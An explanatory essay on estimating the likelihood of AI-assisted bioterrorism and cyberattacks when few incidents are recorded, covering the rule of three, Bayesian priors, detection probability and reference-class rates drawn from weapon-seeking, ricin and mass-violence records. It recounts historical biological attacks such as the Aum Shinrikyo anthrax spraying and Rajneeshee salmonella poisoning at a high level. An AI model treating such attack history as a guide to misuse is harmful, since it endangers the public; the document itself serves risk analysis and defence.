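# Estimating AI Threats When Few Incidents Have Been Recorded

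## What an empty incident record means

Threat estimation means judging how likely a kind of attack is and how much harm it would do. When a kind of attack is common, analysts can start by counting past cases. Attacks that use artificial intelligence often have few recorded cases, though the number varies widely by type. As of December 2026, nobody has recorded an epidemic that an attacker started with an AI system's help, but the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 reported cyberattacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did.

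Those two figures do not measure the relative size of the two dangers. Laboratories have already grown viruses that AI designed, although Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, still placed AI-enabled bioweapons short of being "demonstrably effective". The closest thing to a biological entry in the incident record is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases in which scientists turned to Claude, the company's AI model, for work that could support biological weapons. One was a project on the transmissibility of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic did not claim that these scientists intended harm or treat the cases as a sign that an attack was close. Raj Panjabi, a former head of biosecurity at the White House, thinks most people misread such disclosures, concluding either that biological weapons are now alarmingly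 easy to make or that the safeguards worked and the matter is closed. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argued that the useful question is what the AI could help the person do and what it could not.

### The terms

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a type of attacker, a method and a harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, estimated the risk from one such class, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with it. Righetti left anthrax attacks and state weapons programmes for separate analysis. Bioterrorism in general has a short but real history, including a salmonella attack in Oregon in 1984 and an anthrax release in Tokyo in 1993. Righetti's narrower class has no precedent, with or without AI help, so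 its empty record predates the technology and partly reflects how the class is defined.

The incident record for a class of attack contains only the attacks that somebody has noticed, attributed and reported. If a firm pays a hacker's ransom and tells nobody, the attack does not appear in the record.

Exposure is the time during which a given class of attack could have happened. When the number of possible attackers matters, exposure is that number multiplied by the years. For example, 500 people who have the skill and the materials for four years make 2,000 actor-years. A base rate is how often an event happens per unit of exposure, before considering evidence about the specific case. If a river has flooded a town twice in a century, the base rate is one flood per fifty years, regardless of this week's weather forecast.

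Uplift is the increase in what people can do with an AI system compared with the tools they already had. Suppose 5 of 100 biology students can complete a laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and 15 of 100 similar students can do so when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Anthropic also uses the word for the extra harm that attackers cause with AI, which depends on victims, defences and luck as well as on ability. A student who gains a dangerous skill from AI and never uses it has received uplift in the first sense but caused no harm.

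### Three explanations for an empty record

An empty record can mean that no attacks happened, that attacks happened but nobody recognised them, or that people recognised them but didn't report them or missed the part AI played. These explanations can all be partly true of the same class of attack, and they call for different remedies.

For epidemics, it is plausible that the record is empty because no attack has happened, as an attack would be hard to carry out. Righetti identifies three technical barriers for a lone attacker: finding a virus that could cause an epidemic, acquiring the laboratory skill to make it, and planning an operation that gets past the screening of DNA orders and the police. Panjabi notes that a written protocol does not supply DNA, equipment or a laboratory. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, judged in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*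 (2026) that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks but will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to the biology supply chain. These barriers are a better reason for calm than the empty record, because people can check whether the barriers are still in place.

A terrorist attack can go unrecognised for years. On 29 June 1993 residents of Kameido, a district of Tokyo, complained of foul smells from the headquarters of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group. Two days later a mist was drifting off the roof, and the local environmental office received 118 complaints in a day. Officials, whom the group had refused to let inside, photographed the spraying and refrigerated some of the fluid that ran down the building, but nobody tested it for microbes. The group had been spraying anthrax bacteria in the hope of starting an epidemic. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido,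 Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) recounts that people largely forgot the episode until the police investigated Aum Shinrikyo for its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The public learned in May 1996 that the mist had contained anthrax bacteria. For almost three years, anyone counting anthrax sprayings by terrorists would have recorded zero when the correct number was at least one.

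The Kameido release seems to have infected nobody. The group had used a vaccine strain, the suspension was too weak and the sprayer kept breaking down. When researchers telephoned 39 medical facilities in the area in 1999, no physician recalled a case of anthrax. The lack of infections is largely why the attack stayed hidden, which suggests that failed attempts are the most likely to be missing from a record. The same group made other attempts that apparently failed. *Aum Shinrikyo*, an article on the group's history, describes vehicles driving around government buildings in Tokyo in 1990, and around the imperial palace in 1993, to release botulinum toxin. Leaving out such failures has little effect on an estimate of how many people biological terrorists have killed, but a large effect on an estimate of how often somebody tries. Attempts that failed for technical reasons are also the ones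 whose outcome better technical advice might have changed.

A successful attack can also go unrecognised if its effects look like ordinary misfortune. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious commune contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and 751 people fell ill. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, investigators traced most infections to 10 of the town's 36 restaurants and found genetic markers in the bacteria that pointed to a single origin, but they first concluded that the cause was poor hygiene among food handlers. The outbreak was established as an attack only after the commune's leader fell out with his aides and publicly accused them. A laboratory then matched the bacteria to samples from the commune, about a year after the outbreak. Anthropic raises the same difficulty about chikungunya, which circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to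 tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak.

Other attacks are recognised but never reported, or reported without mention of AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that the usual portals for tracking software vulnerabilities do not typically record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. The companies that run the models hold much of the missing evidence because they can see the conversations. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. That is not a count of attacks, but it gives some idea of how much activity outsiders never see. Even less evidence was public in biology. When Anthropic published its five cases in September 2026, it knew of no other private company that had disclosed evidence of possible misuse of its own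 platform for biological weapons. Anthropic also withheld the countries and institutions involved, which makes it hard for anyone else to check or classify the cases.

The weight each explanation deserves depends on the class of threat. A large epidemic would almost certainly be noticed, but its origin might be disputed for years, and linking it to someone's chatbot sessions would be even harder. A victim of data theft may never learn that it happened.

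### Why old exposure counts for less with AI

Most estimates of rare events assume that the past resembles the present. This is roughly reasonable for floods, because rivers change slowly and an insurer can learn something about next year from a century of records. AI changes so quickly that the assumption soon fails. Anthropic reports that tests clearly put its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company could no longer give that assurance about its September 2026 models. A year without successful misuse of the older models is therefore weak evidence about the newer ones.

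Biological design tools have improved just as quickly. Kaelber gives figures for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a task he considers analogous to altering a virus. About one design in a thousand worked in the laboratory in 2022, and about half did by 2025. The average number of designs a team had to test per success therefore fell from a thousand to two, which is roughly the difference between needing a large programme and needing a small group. He expects the team size and the money needed to keep falling.

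In all 27 of the 2024 cases in *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI only assisted a human. In 2026, as of 17 November, AI had carried out attack work autonomously or semi-autonomously in 79 of 177 cases. Anthropic also found that attackers no longer need to be among the most technically skilled groups to work through every stage of a cyberattack.

An analyst in December 2026 might point out that no lone attacker has started an epidemic with an engineered virus in the four decades since the Oregon poisonings. That record is useful evidence about the risk without AI, but almost all of it comes from years in which no AI system could have helped. It includes only months of exposure to models whose developers cannot vouch for their safety. The older record is still useful for the parts of an attack that AI has not changed much, such as getting materials or wanting to kill strangers. This is a good reason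 to break an attack into steps before deciding how much history to use for each one.

Old incidents can also make today's threat look worse than it is, because defences change too. Jackson and colleagues describe both attack and defence practices as shifting from month to month. One of the scientists in Anthropic's cases was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and the company's filters confined that work to its weakest models, where the help was mostly clerical. An incident from before such filters could overstate what the same person would manage today. Jackson and colleagues also point out that as AI becomes an ordinary part of how attackers work, cases without it will become hard to find, and analysts will lose the comparison they need to work out what AI added.

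### What an estimate is for

Probability estimates matter because they inform decisions. A government with a limited budget has to choose between defences, such as screening orders at DNA suppliers, which Panjabi wants expanded, and a general capacity to fight pandemics of known viruses, which Kaelber regards as the cornerstone. An AI company has to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Righetti had the release decision in mind when he estimated that AI help of a specified kind raises the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%.

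Legislators have begun requiring AI risk assessments before the methods for them are settled. California's SB 53 obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues point out that the evidence needed also depends on how an estimate will be used. Anyone enforcing a limit may need a cautious upper bound, while someone ranking defences may need to know only which one reduces the risk more.

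The evidence for these estimates comes from four sources. Reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events, show how often similar things have happened before. Incident databases show which attacks people have already noticed and written up. Uplift studies measure how much more people can do with an AI system's help by comparing participants who use it with participants who don't. Expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect probability estimates from informed people about quantities that nobody has been able to count or measure. Righetti's estimate draws on case studies, reference classes, interviews and a forecasting survey, and he had to decide for himself how much weight to give each. Jackson and colleagues list finding a principled way to choose these weights as one of the field's open problems.

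## What zero recorded attacks can and cannot show

An empty record doesn't show how often attacks happen, but it makes some rates hard to believe. Ten years without a recorded case would be very strange if a class of attack happened every week, but normal if it happened once a century. Doctors and engineers, who often have to judge the risk of an accident they have not yet had, turned this reasoning into arithmetic that also works for attacks.

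### The highest rate that fits the silence

Suppose that attacks of one class happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year. If a year is divided into n short slices, the chance of an attack in any one slice is r/n, and the chance of no attack all year is (1 − r/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−r), or 2.718 raised to the power −r. Over T years, the chance of no attack is exp(−rT). At a rate of 0.3 a year, or about one attack every three years and four months, the chance of a year without an attack is 74%, and the chance of ten such years in a row is 5%.

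To get an upper limit on the rate, analysts run this calculation backwards and find the rate at which T years without an attack would have had only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, which rounds to 3, so r = 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound. For ten years without an attack, the bound is 0.3 attacks a year, because any higher rate would have produced at least one attack more than 95% of the time. The 5% is a convention, and a stricter analyst who used 1% would get 4.6/T, or 0.46 a year.

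The rule became well known through a 1983 article for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It works for repeated trials as well as for years, so if n patients have no complications, the upper bound on the complication rate is 3/n. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) note in *The First Positive* that this agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point once n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

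One of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples shows how little we may learn from a clean record. A dye that radiologists inject before a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new dye have no such reaction. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. Even if the two dyes were equally dangerous, 167 patients in a row would escape a reaction about 78% of the time, so the result barely helps a hospital choose between them.

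A long enough run of trials without an event can support a claim that the event is rarer than a stated level, but no run is long enough to justify saying that its chance is exactly zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a procedure that declares an event "practically zero" after an unbroken run of non-events, with the required length depending on the level chosen. When the true chance was 1% per trial and the level was 0.5%, the procedure wrongly declared the event "practically zero" only about 0.25% of the time.

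Adding upper bounds together can also greatly overstate the total risk. Suppose ten separate classes of attack have each had no recorded attacks for ten years. Each class has an upper bound of 0.3 attacks a year, and these add up to three a year. But the ten classes combined have also had no recorded attacks for ten years, so the bound on their total rate is 0.3, a tenth of that sum. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding of pessimism as one of the rule's main shortcomings. An analyst who surveys many classes and then writes about those with no recorded attacks can make the opposite error and understate the risk. If 20 classes each had a true rate of 0.3 attacks a year, about one of them would go ten years without an attack by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops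 bounds that allow for many unseen outcomes at once.

### From an upper bound to a best guess

An upper bound is a poor forecast because it is the highest rate the data have not made implausible. Dividing attacks by years gives a forecast of zero, which is no better. To get an estimate in between, statisticians start with a prior, a set of beliefs about the rate before looking at the record, and then update it using the record.

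The oldest method of this kind is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Laplace assumed that every value of the event's yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, was equally likely beforehand. If the event has happened in s of n years, the chance for next year under his rule is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as though the analyst had seen two extra years, one with the event and one without. After ten years without an attack, that is 1/12, or about 8.3%.

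The other common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates than a flat prior does. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the answer would not depend on whether the analyst thinks in attacks per year or years per attack. If the attack rate is constant and no attacks have been recorded, the estimated rate is 0.5 divided by the number of years observed. Ten years without a recorded attack give an estimate of 0.05 attacks a year, or one every 20 years.

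So the same ten years yield 0, 0.05, 0.083 or 0.3, depending on the method. According to Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, a blog post on industrial safety, the engineer Raymond Freeman found 13 different ways to assign a frequency to a disaster that has never happened. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, looked at detectors that count no events and found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, which doesn't use priors. The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it strongly affects an estimate based on a count of zero.

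Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, think it is a mistake to pretend to know nothing before seeing the data. The standard "know-nothing" priors for a single trial put half their weight on chances above 50%, but no radiologist believes that a new dye might harm most patients. They instead used a more realistic prior, in which the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one and had a 95% chance of being less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, the best estimate of the risk was 0.022% and the upper bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound given by the rule of three.

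Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He took the Earth to be about 5,000 years old, which made 1,826,213 sunrises, and the rule put the chance that the sun would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. The formula is for someone who knows only the count, and Laplace added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the formula implies. People have made fun of the calculation ever since, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that many of the critics ignored this explanation.

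Righetti estimated that, without AI's help, the risk of a lone attacker causing an engineered epidemic was 0.15% a year. Forty years with no recorded attacks give much higher figures: the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5% a year, and the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates are 2.4% and 1.25%. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.15% only after 2,000 years with no recorded attacks. An estimate as low as Righetti's may well be right, but it has to rest on other evidence, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work.

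Using the highest of these numbers to be cautious can backfire, as Winkler and his colleagues found. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that the baby, Casey, was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had never given one. The rule of three's "cautious" upper bound overstated the false alarm rate, so it put her chance of having the disorder at only 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using a realistic prior.

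The same thing can happen when an analyst estimates what AI adds to a risk by comparing the risk with and without it. In Righetti's estimates, AI help raises the yearly chance by about 0.85 percentage points, to nearly seven times what it would be without AI. An analyst who set the baseline at 7.5% to be cautious would see the same addition as a rise of about a tenth, and might conclude that AI hardly mattered.

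### Attacks missing from the record

The arithmetic so far assumes that every attack is recorded. Suppose instead that attacks happen at rate r and that each has the same chance d (the detection probability) of being noticed and recorded in the correct class. Recorded attacks then happen at rate d × r, so the chance of an empty record becomes exp(−drT) and the upper bound on r becomes 3/(dT). After ten years without a recorded attack, a detection probability of one in ten raises the bound from 0.3 attacks a year to 3.

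The formula contains d and r only as a product, so an empty record cannot distinguish attacks that are rare from attacks that people rarely notice. This means d has to be estimated from other evidence. Unreported ricin cases and Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax spraying, which went unrecognised for years, both allow rough estimates.

Delays like that make recent months without a recorded attack weaker evidence than they seem. If investigators typically need a year or more to recognise an attack, as they did in Oregon, then an attack last month would almost certainly not be in the record yet, and its absence is almost no evidence that none occurred. The record is least complete for the most recent months, which matter most for a new AI capability.

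The table gives upper bounds and Jeffreys estimates in attacks per year, for records that have stayed empty for different lengths of time.

| Time without a recorded attack | Upper bound, d = 1 | Upper bound, d = 0.1 | Jeffreys estimate, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 60 | 1 |
| 3 years | 1 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 10 years | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 40 years | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.0125 |

The top row applies to a new model. If an AI capability is six months old, the upper bound is six attacks a year even with perfect detection. The models that Anthropic could no longer clearly call safe date from September 2026. By December the world had been exposed to them for about three months, which gives a bound of 12 attacks a year.

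There is little reason to expect 12 engineered epidemics a year, because other evidence, including the total number of epidemics, suggests a much lower rate. A deliberate epidemic might be recorded as natural, but deliberate epidemics cannot outnumber epidemics of uncertain origin. The number of uncertain cases therefore limits the rate even if investigators never identify an attacker. No similar count exists for quieter crimes such as data theft, so a low detection probability weakens the estimate more.

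### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

People who discuss empty records often cite the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". It dates back to at least 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard used it in an argument about how foreign rocks had reached England. Sheppard thought glaciers had carried them, while his opponent, Henry Howorth, thought Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. Howorth asked why nobody had found the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. Sheppard credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself used absence as evidence against a theory that the sea had once covered the land, arguing that the sea would have left traces in innumerable places and there were hardly any.

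Bell was consistent, because whether a missing trace matters depends on how likely it was that a trace would exist and that somebody would find it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, quantifies this.

An analyst might start out thinking that a class of attack is equally likely to have a rate of 0.3 a year or 0.01 a year, which is one a century. Three years then pass without a recorded attack. If every attack is recorded, the chance of this is 41% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the higher rate by the ratio of those two chances, about 0.42. Odds of 1 to 1 become 0.42 to 1, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 30%.

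If only one attack in five is recorded, the chance of recording none is 84% at the higher rate and 99.4% at the lower one. These chances are much closer together, so the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 46%. If no attacks could be detected, it would stay at 50% indefinitely.

Three years without a recorded attack are evidence against the higher attack rate, but they do not prove safety. If an analyst starts with even odds and every attack is detected, those three years cut the odds of the higher rate by more than half, leaving it with a 30% probability. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about ten years without a recorded attack. If only one attack in five is recorded, it takes about 51.

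The conclusion also depends on how confident the analyst was beforehand. An analyst who was 90% sure of the higher rate would still be 79% sure after three years with no recorded attacks, even if any attack would have been recorded.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) criticizes the first misreading as it occurs in medicine. Doctors call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, and they often conclude that the treatments work equally well. In the article's example, researchers comparing two treatments for bleeding veins calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. Even if one treatment had been better by the margin they cared about, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result. The researchers still declared the treatments equally effective, although the data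 were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. If finding something would make a hypothesis more likely, then searching for it and not finding it must make the hypothesis at least slightly less likely. For example, if finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the idea that they share an ancestor, an unsuccessful search for one must count slightly against it. On Sober's reading, people who repeat the slogan are entitled to say only that absence is often very weak evidence.

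Altman and Bland's position is closer to Sober's than it looks. Altman and Bland objected that the 100-patient trial would probably have found nothing whether or not a difference existed, and Sober's argument also makes a null result nearly worthless in that case. On both views, the strength of the evidence from a null result depends on the chance of finding something if it was there. For attacks, that chance depends on the attack rate, the exposure, and the probability of detecting an attack. Altman and Bland would disagree with Sober about whether to treat very weak evidence as no evidence.

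Altman and Bland's own example is a good reason not to dismiss months without recorded attacks. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five found a significant effect on deaths, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. For years, doctors had treated most of those trials as uninformative, though each provided a little evidence. Similarly, one month without a recorded attack provides almost no evidence about the threat, but a hundred such months can matter, provided that somebody would have noticed an attack.

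For the rarest classes, though, even a hundred months without a recorded attack are weak evidence. Suppose the true yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic is either 0.15% or 1%, Righetti's two figures, and an analyst gives each a 50% probability. With perfect detection, one year without such an epidemic would lower the probability of the higher figure to 49.8%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 350 years. The difference between the two figures may decide whether a company should release a model, and no one can learn which is right in time by waiting to see what happens.

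In *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), a reply to Sober, the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that everyone can agree a failed search counts for something, but there is often no agreed way to say how much. The chance of finding a fossil depends on where the creature lived, how it died and where people dug, and scientists will disagree about all of that. If they do find a fossil, it shows that the creature existed, whatever anyone thought the odds of finding it were. Similarly, one confirmed attack would show that its class of attack is possible. But if no attacks have been recorded, one honest analyst could choose a d of 0.9 and another a d of 0.1, and the record could not settle which was right.

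They can argue about d directly. Matthew Brewer, a philosopher who has written about gaps in the geological record, defends provisionally treating absence as evidence, partly because this pushes scientists to examine the assumptions behind the inference. If an official says there have been no AI-assisted poisonings, they can ask which laboratories would have detected one and how often those laboratories test. Altman and Bland similarly suggest first asking anyone who says there is "no evidence" of a danger whether there are any data at all.

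They also doubted that a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. One example they gave in August 1995 was the possible spread of mad cow disease from cattle. In March 1996 the British government accepted that the disease had probably infected people.

### Where the formulas fail

All of these formulas assume a constant rate, which is hard to defend for AI. When the rate changes, a record with no attacks limits the expected total over the whole period to about three, but it does not directly limit today's rate. Suppose the rate has doubled every year for ten years. Most of the expected attacks then fall in the last two or three years, and the upper bound on the current rate is about 2.1 a year, seven times the bound for a constant rate. Under yearly doubling, a century with no recorded attacks would give the same 2.1, because the early years add almost nothing to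 the expected total.

*A Natural Law of Succession* mentions that critics have accused Laplace's rule of giving new kinds of event both too much and too little probability. The rule can make both errors with attacks. After ten years with no recorded attacks, it gives the same 8.3% chance in the next year to an attack that no one could carry out and to one that became easy last month.

Attacks also come in clusters. The formulas treat each attack as independent, but one group may try repeatedly, and one published method may attract a dozen imitators. Suppose attacks come in bursts of ten but still average 0.3 a year over the long run. Bursts then come only 0.03 times a year, and the chance of ten years without an attack is 74%, compared with 5% under the simple formula. The upper bound on the average rate rises tenfold, to 3 attacks a year. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts with botulinum toxin and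 anthrax were one such cluster, made by a single determined group rather than by several groups each trying once. A record without such a group could stay empty for a long time and then fill quickly.

Unlike floods and other natural hazards, attackers adapt to defenses by looking for methods that defenders neglect. Some try to keep d low by deleting logs or choosing a disease that circulates naturally. Attackers may also learn from failed attempts and near misses while the count stays at zero.

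Defenders change their behaviour too. An absence of recorded attacks while DNA screening is strict and chatbots are cautious is evidence about the risk under those conditions. If a government ended DNA screening because ten years had passed without a recorded attack, the upper bound of 0.3 attacks a year would no longer apply, because it was estimated from years when suppliers were still screening orders.

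## Borrowing a base rate from similar events

When a class of attack has no recorded cases, an analyst can count similar events instead. No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic, but people have sought biological weapons, plotted to kill presidents and deliberately crashed airliners, and those events are frequent enough to yield a rate. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting. The analyst chooses comparable past events, counts them, divides the count by the exposure, and adjusts the result for how the new case differs.

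A couple planning a new kitchen may expect it to take six weeks because the tasks in their plan add up to six weeks. If 20 of their neighbours' kitchens took ten weeks on average, ten weeks is a better starting point, which the couple can then adjust for a smaller room or a slower builder. The neighbours' average includes delays from late deliveries and burst pipes, which no one puts in a plan. Someone who estimates the risk of an attack by imagining how it would unfold makes the same mistake as the couple, usually by leaving out the ways in which attackers give up, get caught or change their minds.

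### How often would somebody try?

Righetti used reference classes to estimate how often someone would try to cause an epidemic. He defined trying as at least a month of serious effort in a given year, since the laboratory work alone would take that long. This excludes people who would only tell a pollster that humanity deserves a pandemic.

His closest reference class was people who had sought biological weapons. A University of Maryland database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 48 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. He dropped the cases involving toxins, which are poisons that do not spread from person to person, and had 13 left. At least half of the people whose education he could establish had a degree, so he counted half of the 13, or 6.5. For the exposure, he used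 about 21 million people worldwide with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and enough money to try, over 30 years, or 630 million person-years. Dividing 6.5 by that gives about one attempt a year per 100 million people.

The count and the exposure have to cover the same people. He halved the count because he was dividing by graduates only. If he had kept all 13 cases and divided by graduates, the rate would have doubled for no good reason.

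The count also depends on what the analyst treats as one event. In November 2026, federal authorities charged an Oklahoma man with mailing hundreds of letters containing white powder to public officials. According to MPR News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026), the FBI found that the powder was yeast or flour, though laboratories had not fully tested every letter. An analyst could count this as hundreds of attacks, one attacker or no biological weapons. The figure of hundreds is useful for estimating how many mailrooms will need to evacuate, but the number of people in this case who tried to cause an epidemic is probably zero.

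Righetti did the same division for other kinds of rare violence. The rates below are per million people a year.

| Reference class | Count | People exposed | Rate | How he read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicide attempts by airline pilots | 6 since 1970 | 333,000 pilots | 0.3 | Far too high |
| US mass shootings | 845 in 1976–2018 | 250 million adults | 0.08 | Far too high |
| US mass shootings in public | 158 in 1976–2018 | 250 million adults | 0.015 | Far too high |
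| Individuals seeking biological agents | 6.5 in 1993–2024 | 21 million graduates | 0.01 | Close |
| Plots to kill a US president | 32 since 1945 | 175 million adults | 0.0025 | Close |

He thought epidemic terrorism was probably more than ten times rarer than the shootings and the pilot suicides. A tenth of the rate for public mass shootings is 0.0015, well below the 0.01 he got from people seeking biological agents. He did not set his estimate that low because he also suspected that public records miss a large share of attempts.

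The main text of his report overstates the rate of presidential plots by a factor of more than 30. It gives about 0.1 per million person-years, instead of 0.0025, and treats this as a fair guide to how often people would attempt epidemic terrorism. It gets 0.1 by dividing the 32 plots by 400 million person-years. But 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years, or roughly 400 million for each plot, as he calculates in the appendix. The correct rate is a reason to lower the estimate below the 0.01 from weapon-seekers, whereas the main text's rate would be a reason to raise it.

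The main text uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, with a 90% credible interval from 0.003 to 0.3. It uses 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, partly because they know more about what is possible and are more likely to succeed. The appendix gives 0.001 for a typical person, which is a thirtieth of the graduates' figure and below its interval. Righetti's model multiplies its inputs, so if every group's rate were thirty times lower, the estimated risk would be too.

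Part of the difference comes from a second method in the appendix, which starts from beliefs instead of incidents. He compared the size of online communities devoted to misanthropy, radical environmentalism and the apocalypse with the size of mainstream ones, and estimated that about 450,000 Americans hold views that could be used to justify an epidemic. He then looked at how often jihadists, far-right extremists and disruptive environmental protesters act on their beliefs. His median estimate was one attempt by an American adult every ten years, with a range of one every seven months to one every 180 years. He treats this as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who kill for non-ideological reasons.

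His survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters gave much higher numbers, from about 0.01 to 100 attempts per million science graduates a year. With 20 million graduates, a rate of 0.0025 means one attempt worldwide every 20 years, 0.01 means one every five years, and 0.1 means two a year. A rate of 100 means that 2,000 graduates a year each spend at least a month on a weapon meant to cause an epidemic. It is hard to believe that so many people would leave almost no trace with police, neighbours or suppliers. He suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and used the survey only as an upper bound.

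None of these classes includes help from capable AI, so an analyst who wants a current rate has to adjust for it. For a scenario where AI systems can coach people through the work, Righetti doubled the rate for science graduates from 0.03 to 0.06 and left the rate for biologists with doctorates unchanged. He could not have borrowed that doubling from any class of past events.

### How often do attempts succeed?

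Reference classes can also supply success rates. Righetti wanted to estimate the chance that somebody able to make a virus in ideal conditions would also manage the practical side, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. In the Maryland database, 263 of 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon succeeded, or 45%. The rate was lower for individuals, who succeeded in 21 of 82 cases, and for biological agents, where 26 of 130 attempts succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases, or 21%.

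The narrower group resembles the threat more closely, but it has fewer cases. Even if the database were complete, 10 successes in 48 attempts would be consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 34%.

He thought the database had missed many attempts, mostly failures, because a terrorist who obtains a weapon is easier to notice than one who gives up. If there was one unrecorded failure for each of the 38 recorded ones, the true success rate would be 10 in 86, or 12%. He also thought the recorded rate could be too low, because many of the attempts involved closely watched substances such as sarin, a nerve agent, whereas ordinary biology equipment is easier to buy.

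When failed attempts are missing from the record, attempts look rarer than they are and each one looks more likely to succeed. These errors cancel if the analyst takes the number of attempts and the success rate from the same record. For example, 48 attempts with a 21% success rate and 86 attempts with a 12% success rate both give about ten successes. But an analyst who raises the number of attempts to allow for secret failures and keeps the 21% success rate will predict too many successes.

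For other comparisons, he could judge only whether the success rate was likely to be too high or too low. Of 23 sophisticated, high-value heists, 18 succeeded, or 78%. He used this as an upper bound, since the robbers had better resources than a lone terrorist and the case studies probably over-represent successful heists. Of the 32 presidential plots, two injured or killed the president. He took that 6% as a lower bound, because few targets have such heavy protection.

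From all this he estimated a success rate of around 20% for novices in general. He then raised it, because anyone who has already mastered the laboratory work is likely to be unusually able and determined. He gives the raised figure as 50% in the text of his report but 26% in the table of inputs. Moving from 26% to 50% would nearly double the estimated number of capable novices, which is a large effect for an adjustment made by judgement alone.

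### The ricin cases that nobody counts

People have tried to use ricin, a poison from castor beans, often enough to compare the public record with what specialists believe. Righetti counted about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or about 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use ricin, over 30 times the public rate. If they are right, the detection probability is about 3%.

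One reason to believe them is that the police have little obligation to publicise such cases. Righetti cites an FBI report that describes no mandatory system for reporting ideologically motivated crimes that state and local agencies handled themselves. Other cases surface only in local news. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reported that a federal grand jury had indicted a 34-year-old man from East Cleveland. Such a case gets onto a public list only if somebody reads the report and adds it.

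Different definitions may explain part of the thirtyfold gap, but probably not most of it. The experts were talking about intentions, and a person can intend to use ricin, read about it for a week and lose interest. Public incidents mostly involve people who made, held or mailed the poison, and their motives vary. One actress mailed ricin to politicians to frame her husband, and prosecutors believed that a man in another case had no plan to use the ricin he had made. Counting every such case since 2001, whatever the motive, gives at least a dozen, or about 0.5 a year. Counting only people who meant to kill strangers gives fewer.

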